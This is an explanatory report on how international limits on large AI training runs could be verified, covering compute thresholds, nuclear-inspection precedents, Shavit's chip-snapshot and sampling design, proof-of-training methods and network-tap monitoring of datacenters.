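# Verifying International AI Agreements by Monitoring Large Datacenters

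## What an agreement would have to check, and the nuclear inspection model

In arms control, verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several international agreements that would limit the largest AI training runs, and most rely on controlling hardware. A very large run needs thousands of specialized chips in a building with a lot of electricity and cooling, and inspectors can count chips and visit buildings. No such agreement exists yet. The closest models are the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, and the proposals borrow heavily from them.

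### Training runs and how their size is counted

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called weights, and a training run is the computation that sets them. The computer takes a batch of text or other data, measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Running the finished model to produce outputs is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

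The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. For most language models, this is approximately six times the number of weights used on each token (a word or a piece of one) times the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of late 2024, uses about 37 billion weights on each token, and its developers trained it on about 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

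Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at 16-bit precision, or 8.64 × 10^19 a day at full speed. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore take about 116,000 chip-days. Real runs are slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At 40% utilization, the same run takes about 290,000 chip-days, which is nearly 800 years on one chip or 29 days on 10,000. The chips have to exchange results throughout the run, so developers usually put them close together and connect them with very fast cables. Newer chips are faster than the H100, so proposals count capacity in H100-equivalents.

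### The four checks

Suppose an agreement bans runs above 10^25 FLOP. One state, the Prover, has to show that it is complying, and another state or an international body, the Verifier, has to check. The Prover reports a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP at a datacenter it has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, divides the Verifier's task into four checks.

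- The declared work happened as reported. The reported code and data really did produce the reported model; otherwise the records of a small run could cover for a large one.
- The declared work obeys the rules. Its operations come to less than the limit and, if the agreement also demands safety tests, the model passed them.
- The declared datacenter did nothing else. A site with 30,000 chips could do the reported run on a third of them and a forbidden run on the rest.
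- The Prover has no large datacenter that it never declared, and no scattered collection of chips that could do the work of one.

Success at three of the four checks is worth little if the fourth fails, because a cheating state will exploit the weakest. Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of chips for several months, which excludes most research and nearly all private computing. A 10^25 FLOP run on 3,000 H100s, which takes a little over three months, falls within that range. They conclude that states could eventually make all four checks with a good deal of redundancy, using devices in or around the chips and people with inside knowledge. However, the devices will probably remain open to circumvention until they have had much more research and testing. The analysis also sets aside whether a given technical rule makes anyone safer, and a state could comply fully with a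 FLOP limit that was set at the wrong level.

### Limits and inspection powers in the draft agreements

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight sets of proposals and found that only four name a limit. One is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute believes that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. The other three proposals are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

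| Proposal | Ban on runs above | License or monitoring for runs above | Limits on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of existing models) | 10^22 FLOP | monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | license above about 100 H100s, ban above about 10,000 |
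| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | license above about 1,000 H100s, ban above about 100,000 |

The bans set limits that differ by a factor of a thousand. On the assumptions used above, 1,000 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in a month, while 100,000 of them need more than nine months to reach 10^27. A low limit therefore means the Verifier must look for much smaller hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as limits fall, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of any agreement to fail, because satellite images become unreliable below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents.

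Scher and colleagues accept that difficulty to gain a safety margin. Nobody knows how large a training run would produce a dangerous model, so their ban starts slightly below the size of the runs that produced near-leading models in mid-2025. They also cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If so, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take 10^24 in about two years, and a fixed limit will allow increasingly capable models. Their draft therefore also bans some AI research, which is far more contentious than counting chips.

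The draft requires each state to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities within 120 days and to hand over a register of the chips' locations, quantities, connections and, where available, serial numbers. The state must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The threshold of 16 follows from the draft's training limits. In the draft's calculation, 16 H100s running faster 8-bit operations at 50% utilization reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24.

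Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would first have to report the training code, the data and the expected size. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would each have to approve the run in writing. They could examine the data under supervision but could not take any of it away. An international technical body could demand copies of the model during training and order a pause. The state would accept continuous monitoring of every declared cluster, whatever the cluster was used for. This might include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and rerunning declared work. If the technical body could not get enough assurance this way, the chips would have to be switched off. A party that suspected activity elsewhere could demand an inspection at short notice, known as a challenge inspection. A council would have to approve these inspections, and its first two members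 would be the United States and China, the states most likely to be challenged.

All this concerns training. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Once models could do a substantial part of AI research, an agreement would also have to cover inference, which is harder to monitor than training. Their judgment is now more than a year old, so the draft's gap on inference is more serious than it was then.

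### How nuclear inspection works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks whether states that have renounced nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Most of its inspections verify compliance with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970.

Each state keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium and reports its stocks and transfers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors then visit, count the items, weigh and measure a sample of them, and compare the results with the state's accounts. If more material is missing than measurement error can explain, they ask the state to account for it. The agency plans its work around fixed quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, at which it can no longer rule out the possibility of a bomb. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened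 a container, and cameras record activity around the material. The agency also studies satellite images for signs of unreported buildings and activities.

That search became much more important after 1991, when inspectors uncovered a secret weapons program in Iraq. The agency had been inspecting Iraq's declared sites for years, but correct accounts for those sites had not revealed the undeclared work. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol, which gives it more information and wider access in the states that accept it. The fourth check is the AI counterpart of this search for undeclared work.

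The agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* It has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals, according to agency figures quoted by Scher and colleagues.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

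AI chips suit this kind of accounting because they are discrete objects, which are easier to count than powder or liquid in a processing plant, and because they come from a narrow supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, according to Scher and colleagues, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors could begin counting at the factory, although China is building its own supply chain and millions of chips are already in use.

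The comparison fails at the next step, which is telling permitted activity from forbidden activity. Power-reactor fuel usually contains 3% to 5% uranium-235 and weapons-grade uranium about 90%, so inspectors can tell them apart with an instrument. A permitted run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a forbidden one of 2 × 10^25 FLOP use the same chips, in the same building, for the same kind of arithmetic, and differ only in how long they last or how many chips they use. The Verifier can work out what a state could do from a complete count of its chips, but to learn what the state did, it needs evidence about the computation itself, which the owner has strong commercial and military reasons to keep secret. A compute threshold also goes out of date, because the amount of computation needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, whereas the significance of eight kilograms of plutonium changes little from year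 to year.

NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense-policy institute, objects more broadly that it is a category error to treat AI as a weapon that treaties can count and cap. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that the rivalry is an industrial one over computing power, chip factories, talent and energy, which arms control was not designed to handle. The description is largely right, but it casts more doubt on whether governments would agree to a limit than on whether one could be checked. Computing power, one of the inputs the paper lists, can be counted, but two governments that regard it as the basis of national strength might not agree to cap it.

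### The test-ban dispute and three warnings

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgments rather than seismologists' figures. They reflected how much doubt each government could live with and how much spying it thought an inspection would permit. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and they never settled on a number. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

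Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, draws three warnings from this and other episodes. One is that the access needed to reassure the Verifier also exposes the Prover. To confirm that a run stayed below a limit, an inspector may need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. Those facts also show how quickly a state could mobilize its computing power and which sites do secret work. Daley places datacenters between two older cases: missile silos, which are easy to see and serve one purpose, and fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

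He also warns that better monitoring can make spying easier. A rival may be able to work out a laboratory's schedule by combining a series of bare compliance reports with satellite images, hiring records and power data, and it can store the reports to analyze years later with stronger AI. Finally, he warns that no instrument can settle how much verification is enough. Opponents of a nuclear test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The physics was sound, but building such a cavity in secret would have been very hard, and each side stressed the assumptions that suited it. A compute limit would lead to the same kind of dispute over how small a hidden run the Verifier must be able to detect, and with what probability.

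These problems make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves doubt, and opponents at home use that doubt to demand even more intrusive inspections. Daley proposes modest remedies. Monitoring equipment should release the compliance result and as little else as possible, in a way the inspected state can audit, and experts from both sides should test it before governments fix their positions. He cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI would need much shorter development cycles. Detection also has to be fast, because if the Verifier learns of a forbidden 29-day run on the fortieth day, the Prover may already have copied the model.

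The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a more encouraging precedent. Under it, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked the trucks that came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Rivals can evidently tolerate a permanent foreign presence at a sensitive site. The inspectors at Votkinsk had no right to enter the factory, but they didn't need one because a missile of the banned type had to leave through the gate on a large vehicle. Similar checks at a datacenter's gate would miss a model sent out over a network cable.

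### Who would do the inspecting

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied a database at Uppsala University that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. In multilateral treaties, inspectors from an international institution did the work in 47% of cases. Institutional inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as national inspectors did.

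They therefore argue for a new body modeled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 100 inspectors and long experience working with private industry. Findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as politically motivated, and dozens of states cannot easily arrange to inspect one another. The new body would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, with site visits to follow up anomalies. Some anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, because states have tended not to demand one when the suspect has a powerful protector.

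The figures describe what negotiators chose, which is weaker evidence than a record of what worked, and even among multilateral treaties fewer than half the mechanisms used institutional inspectors. If the most important agreement is between Washington and Beijing, the same data point toward mutual inspection, which is close to what Scher and colleagues propose. The monitoring network also has a weakness, because its electricity records would come from companies under the jurisdiction of the state being monitored. The worldwide system of stations for detecting nuclear tests, which the network resembles, can pick up seismic waves from across borders. Staffing would be hard too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at the leading AI companies.

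### Where US-China diplomacy stands

Washington and Beijing have begun to talk about AI safety, but the talks are much narrower than an agreement to monitor datacenters would be. They grew out of a summit in Beijing in May 2026. China announced them as a formal outcome of the summit, while the United States had issued no similar statement when Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* appeared. On September 21, Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two sides would continue talking and had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Five days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a channel for handling such incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* described the Washington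 summit as having no major breakthroughs.

Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned at the meeting that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export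 controls, which bear directly on any count of chips, remained unresolved.

A channel for reporting incidents depends on each government's willingness to report them, and a promise about military decisions is a statement of policy. Neither would give one country's inspectors access to the other's datacenters.

Discussion has gone further outside government. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay on the lessons of nuclear verification, urges technical preparation even while a political opening seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. On November 24, American, Chinese and European researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It examines how to turn broad aims into checkable claims, and considers verification through oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure. It describes some of the available mechanisms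 as more mature than others, and calls for further research and testing, involving governments and industry, before anyone settles on a mutually acceptable arrangement.

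## Shavit's 2023 design: chip logs, training records and random inspections

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes recording what AI chips compute, because a finished computation, unlike uranium, leaves no material for inspectors to measure. The chips would log brief traces of their work, their owners would have to explain each trace, and inspectors would examine a random sample of the chips.

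Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind presented in 2022, and training it took 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. Catching a Chinchilla means showing that somebody secretly did a training run of that kind. Shavit assumes that the Prover will cheat only if it can still appear to comply, so a refusal to cooperate would be a sign of guilt.

### Snapshots on the chip

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights into pieces, called shards, and put one on each chip. Training keeps updating the shards, so each chip's memory always holds a current piece of the model. In the proposed design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) interrupts the work at random moments, copies the shard to storage that the Prover controls, and computes a hash of the copy. In Shavit's examples, each chip does this once every ten days on average. The timing has to be random because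 an owner who knew the schedule could load other weights just beforehand.

The Verifier receives only the hash. The firmware either writes the hash to memory that no other software can change, or signs it and sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts. The hash does not reveal the weights, but if the Verifier later asks for the shard, only the original will match the hash.

Chips would accept only firmware signed by the chipmaker, and chipmakers would sign only versions that keep the log. These protections would stop most owners, but a government with unlimited access to its own chips could probably defeat them, so inspectors would also examine the hardware. They would confirm the serial number, read the stored hashes and look for tampering, since most physical attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide. A state that did not want foreigners in its datacenters could remove the storage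 drives and send the servers to a neutral site for inspection.

### Training transcripts and the chip directory

A hash does not show what kind of training run a shard came from, so the Prover must supply a training transcript for each logged shard. The transcript contains the code and settings, the data in the order of use, and copies of the weights saved along the way. Rerunning part of the training should reproduce the logged shard, and the transcript then shows how large the run was. Small runs need transcripts too, because an unexplained shard could have come from a run of any size.

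Inspectors also need a complete list of chips from which to draw their sample. Shavit proposes a directory, run by a consortium of governments, to record each chip's path from the factory through cutting and packaging to its first owner, as well as any later resale or loss. If chips went missing on the way, the last holder would be responsible for them. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make sufficiently advanced chips, so the consortium would have few places to watch. The random inspections would also check the directory's accuracy, because an owner who had secretly sold a chip could not show it to inspectors.

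The design fails if any of these parts is missing. Without snapshots, an owner could hand over a perfect transcript of a small run and hide the large one. Without transcripts, the Verifier would have only hashes it could not interpret. Without physical inspections, an owner could disable the logging. If the directory omitted some chips, their owner could train on them with no risk that they would be selected for inspection.

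### How many chips to inspect

A large run uses thousands of chips, and a snapshot from any one of them can expose it. Inspectors can therefore work with a small sample. Shavit's formula for its size is:

s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm/T)

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period.
- p is the probability of detection that the Verifier wants.
- H is the compute threshold in FLOP.
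- a is the number of FLOP that one chip can do in a day.
- T is the number of days in which the Prover does H FLOP of forbidden work.
- C is the number of chips that the Prover owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.
- Tm is the length of the monitoring period in days.

Performing H FLOP in T days takes at least H/(aT) chips running at full speed, so a chip drawn at random took part with probability H/(aTC). To expose the run, the chip must also have logged a snapshot, and the probability that it logs at least one in Tm days is 1 − e^(−f × Tm). Multiplying the two probabilities gives q, the chance that a single inspection exposes the run. All s inspections miss with probability (1 − q)^s. Setting this equal to 1 − p and taking logarithms gives the fraction in the formula. The last factor, Tm/T, reduces the number of inspections needed per period when a run lasts for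 several periods, because the hashes stay on the chips, giving inspectors several chances to find them.

Suppose the Prover owns 100,000 H100s, H is 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, T and Tm are both 30 days, f is 0.1, and the Verifier wants a 90% chance of detection. The forbidden run needs at least 3,819 chips, or 3.8% of the total. Each of those chips has a 95% chance of holding a snapshot, so one inspection has a 3.6% chance of exposing the run. Just over 62 inspections a month, or about 758 a year, raise that chance to 90%. Shavit's table gives 771, which matches the result of approximating ln(1 − q) as −q for small q. Either way, inspectors see fewer than 1% of the chips in a year. The formula assumes that the Prover runs its chips at full utilization. At 40% utilization, the run would occupy 2.5 times as many chips, so about 295 inspections a year would be enough.

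Smaller runs and larger stocks of chips need far more inspections, as Shavit's figures for the same settings show.

| Size of run (H) | Inspections a year among 100,000 H100s | Inspections a year among 10 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP (Chinchilla) | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP (PaLM, a Google model of 2022) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
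| 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

The guarantee covers only runs of at least 2H. A snapshot from the first H FLOP doesn't prove a violation, since the Prover could have stopped there legally, and a run that ends just above H leaves almost no later snapshots to find. In the example, the Verifier has a 90% chance of detection only for runs of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP or more. It could halve H to be stricter, but would then need roughly twice as many inspections. Shavit argues that missing a smaller violation may not matter much, because models improve slowly with extra computation. The formula also guarantees detection only within Tm days of the end of a run. To intervene earlier, the Verifier would have to set H well below the real limit.

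A Prover gains little by changing how many chips a training run uses or how long it lasts. If it uses fewer chips for longer, inspectors are less likely to sample one of them in any given month, but they have more months to find the run. Shavit calculates that making the run even 100 times longer in this way lowers the probability of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely. Collusion is a greater danger, because a government could make many companies each contribute a few chips. Treating all the chips in a country, or in the world, as one pool would address this, but it requires a much larger inspectorate.

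### How many inspectors

Shavit estimated how many inspectors the design would need in a future world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a training run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days, with 90% probability, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that requires about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

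The research group Epoch AI estimates that there are 20.2 million AI chips. If each is treated as an H100 and the other assumptions stay the same, the formula gives about 154 inspectors for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about 1,540 for 10^24, the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban new runs. Both results were calculated for this report. The number of inspections depends on total computing capacity, so these results are right if the 20.2 million are H100-equivalents, but too low if they are physical chips, many of them faster than an H100.

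On these numbers, staffing is not a serious obstacle at 10^25 FLOP, though it could become one at 10^24. The weakest assumption is that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day. Nobody has tested that rate against an owner trying to hide tampering. The estimate also leaves out the work of checking the transcripts.

### Checking that a transcript is genuine

Repeating every training run in full would take as much computation as the original training. Shavit therefore starts from proof of learning, a method that Jia, Yaghini and colleagues designed in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) to settle disputes over who trained a model and to check training done on other people's computers. The trainer saves the weights at intervals and records the data used in between. The checker picks a few intervals, repeats the training from the weights saved at the start of each, and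 compares the result with the next saved weights. The checker accepts small differences because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

Jia and colleagues argued that inventing a false training history would take at least as much computation as honest training. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), other researchers later found ways to produce false proofs with little computation.

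An arms control agreement would need a stricter standard even if those attacks had failed. A thief who claims somebody else's model does not know how its owner trained it, and has no reason to use more computation than honest training would take. A cheating state knows the true history, can alter it selectively, and may be willing to use twice the computation to hide a forbidden run. Shavit calls the stricter standard proof of training transcript. The check must be quick, and producing a transcript that passes it but differs substantially from the true one must take as much computation as possible. Shavit defined this standard but did not have a method that met it.

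Shavit suggested some partial defenses. A Prover could disguise one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended, so the rules should require every run to start from random weights generated from a short seed, which the Verifier can check. He also suggested that the Prover commit to its data and settings by logging a hash of them before training begins. It cannot know then which weights the chips will record, so it cannot prepare a false history that leads to them.

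The Prover will not want to show its data and weights to a rival, so Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a set of computers with no outside connection and no permanent storage, which a neutral party or both sides together would oversee. The Verifier enters the hashes it has collected, and the Prover loads the corresponding files. The cluster checks the files against the hashes, repeats the chosen stretches of training, compares the result with the logged shard, and reports only pass or fail. It can then test whether the run obeyed the rules. Building such a cluster is hard because each side must be sure that the other has not tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

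### Better transcript checks since 2023

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added two tests that need less computation. The first uses the fact that a model temporarily does unusually well on text it has just seen. If the Prover trained on the data it reports for an interval, the next saved copy of the weights should show this effect. The second derives the random seed from hashes of the whole dataset, and the seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data changes the order completely, so the Prover cannot easily swap in another dataset afterwards.

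Choi and colleagues tried these tests on GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, and on other models with up to a billion. Using 1% of the data and about 1.3% of the computation used for training, the tests exposed histories that joined two different runs, contained invented intermediate weights or listed data that the trainer had skipped. The memorization test could not detect extra data that the trainer had kept secret, because the checker did not know what to look for. Repeating the affected interval revealed the extra data, but a modest amount in a few intervals could escape notice. Choi and colleagues do not claim that the method is provably secure, and the seed test does not work for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its data during training. That limitation matters more now than in 2023, because developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning for their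 leading models.

Later work has removed some of the uncertainty about repeating a run. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) repeated 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights and got exactly the same numbers each time, which leaves a cheater no margin of error in which to hide changes. However, they were fine-tuning existing models by training a small add-on, which is much simpler than a large run across thousands of chips, and their auditor could see the data. Sampling can also miss isolated cheating. A random check of 10 steps out of 200 has a 5% chance of finding a single false step, and a 41% chance of finding at least one if there are ten. This weakness is tolerable for a FLOP limit because a large hidden run involves many steps.

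Some methods now come with security proofs. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe a system that records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every training step and reruns randomly chosen steps. They prove a limit on the chance that a false record will pass. The system slowed the training of a 2-billion-weight model by at most 19%. But the fast version relies on a disguised program running on the trainer's machine, and assumes that the trainer cannot forge or alter it. That assumption may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, the system's intended use, but not for a government that employs hackers.

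Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that assumption. They use cryptography to show that a computation was correct without revealing the data, but they are slow to produce. Proving one fine-tuning step on a model with 3 to 13 billion weights takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a review by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026). At that ratio, proving a 29-day run on 10,000 chips would occupy 10 million chips for 29 days. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider the computation needed to prove a large language model's training prohibitive, and instead prove how the finished model performs on tests that an auditor chooses. Their method could confirm a safety test result but not the number of FLOP used to train the model.

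By late 2026, no proof-of-training method had both a security proof that would hold against a state and overhead low enough for a large training run. Ansari (2026) reached a similar judgment about the whole design in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. He rated physical inspection as usable now and chip registries as achievable in the near term, but put proof of training among the mechanisms that still need research and development.

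### The gaps Shavit named, and his replies

Shavit presented the design as a list of problems to solve, and acknowledged that one of the largest was that nobody had a secure way to check transcripts. He argued that the Prover must commit to a transcript without knowing which tests the Verifier will use, and that the Verifier could keep a collection of secret tests, as the IAEA does. The fear of an unexpected test might deter a state that badly wants to appear compliant. This argument is sensible, but it doesn't tell the Verifier how likely a forged transcript is to pass. The 90% in the sampling formula is only the chance of finding a relevant snapshot, and the overall chance of catching the Prover is lower if it can forge a transcript that explains the snapshot.

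Older chips are another gap. When Shavit wrote, owners already had hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features and some in places that governments could not identify. He expected these chips to matter less as newer ones overtook them, and accepted that until then they would limit how small a training run the system could detect. His argument is weaker now that millions more chips are in use without snapshot logging. But the H100 already checks that its firmware carries a valid signature, as Ansari notes, so a logging update is conceivable for some existing chips. For new on-chip monitoring hardware, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, then another four years before enough chips have it.

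The Verifier must also trust whoever makes the chips. A chipmaker could work with its government to build in a secret way to turn off the log. Shavit recommends open designs for the security components so that rival states can examine them, but an open design does not prove that the factory followed it, and he leaves the wider problem of supply-chain sabotage unsolved. China would have reason to doubt logs from American chips in American datacenters, and the United States would have the same doubts about Chinese chips. Monitoring devices outside the chip could reduce the need to trust chipmakers, because the Verifier could help build them.

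Work unrelated to AI leaves the most damaging gap in the guarantee. The same chips can run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit knew of no simple way to tell these from training. He concluded that some chips would have to be exempt, and that the Verifier should press owners to enroll more of them over time. He also suggested saving snapshots of memory and code from every chip and sorting them later. Automatic classifiers have recognized AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative tests, according to Ansari, but nobody has tested them systematically against owners who disguise their work. Even a small exemption could let an owner cheat. In the example of 100,000 chips, the forbidden work needs fewer than 4% of them at full speed, or fewer than 10% at 40% utilization, so an owner with a tenth of its chips exempt could do all of it on those chips, where no firmware keeps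 a log.

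## Checking declared datacenters: network taps, recomputation and power measurements

Governments have good reason to distrust a rival's chips, and therefore the snapshots that rely on them in Shavit's design. A saboteur at the factory can alter the chemical doping of the silicon without adding circuitry or changing the layout, and this is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) gives this as one reason to stop trying to build an AI chip that two rival states could both trust. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to make electronics that both sides would accept, but have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

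Many later proposals therefore put the monitoring equipment outside the chip, which would also let engineers add it to existing datacenters without waiting years for new chips.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues sort the ways of checking an agreement into six layers. They argue that any one layer, fully developed, could verify compliance, and that several together would cover each other's weaknesses.

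| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip logs traces of its own work | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments help estimate how much computing a site did, and a trusted cluster repeats some of the declared work | Nobody has a proven way to turn power readings into an amount of computation |
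| Whistleblower programs | Staff receive protection and incentives for reporting violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

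The last three layers need little or no new technology and could start soonest. Chip features might eventually provide the most precise information, while taps and sensors are the best prospect for hardware already in use. The layers are less independent than the table suggests, because taps and sensors both need trusted clusters to analyze what they collect. A state that compromised those clusters would weaken both layers at once.

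*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) analyzed several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. It proposed "digital perimeters", which commit the Prover to a record of a cluster's traffic. The most detailed recent designs build on this idea.

### Recording all the traffic and checking a sample

Cankaya's design, from a working draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of them. When a customer sends a question to a model in a monitored datacenter, the question and the answer both pass through a network tap at the boundary of a group of servers. The tap divides the stream into blocks, hashes each block and sends only the hashes to the Verifier, without interpreting the data. The Prover stores the data itself and a manifest of what each stretch of traffic contained.

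Later, the Verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the Prover must load the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside its own datacenter. This set contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, runs the model on the question again and compares the result with the recorded answer. It also tests whether the work obeyed the agreement's rules. Nothing leaves the isolated area unless the clusters agree, and if they find no problem, the Verifier learns only which hashes passed.

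Shavit's trusted cluster had to satisfy both sides, whereas here each side relies on its own machines. Those machines still need protection, because rerunning a large model takes fast, complicated AI chips that their owner cannot fully inspect. Each side therefore uses a small, simple computer to control these chips. That computer gives the chips the question but not the recorded answer, so a sabotaged chip cannot simply return the answer the Prover wants.

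The Prover fails the check if it cannot produce the data or if the data does not match the hash. A rerun that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a false declaration, a badly configured machine or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Treating every fault as cheating would soon wreck the agreement, but accepting every excuse would make cheating easy. Cankaya wants the two sides to measure the ordinary fault rate beforehand and agree on how to investigate, but does not propose a procedure.

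The draft aims for a system that costs less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, as much as the hardware it monitors, and that engineers could install within weeks or months. Nobody has yet built the whole system, so these targets are untested.

### How the Prover can accept the Verifier's tap

The tap handles the Prover's most valuable data, so the Prover needs to know that the tap sends out only hashes. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) use passive optical splitters for this in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The simplest splitter consists of glass fibers fused together so that light entering one continues along two. It contains no electronics, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

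The splitter sends one copy of the tap's output toward the Verifier and another back to the Prover. The Prover has the original traffic, so it can compute the same hashes and check whether the tap has added anything. A malicious tap might still hide a message in the timing or color of the light. To prevent this, the Prover's equipment retransmits the signal, and another splitter lets the Verifier confirm that the hashes have not changed.

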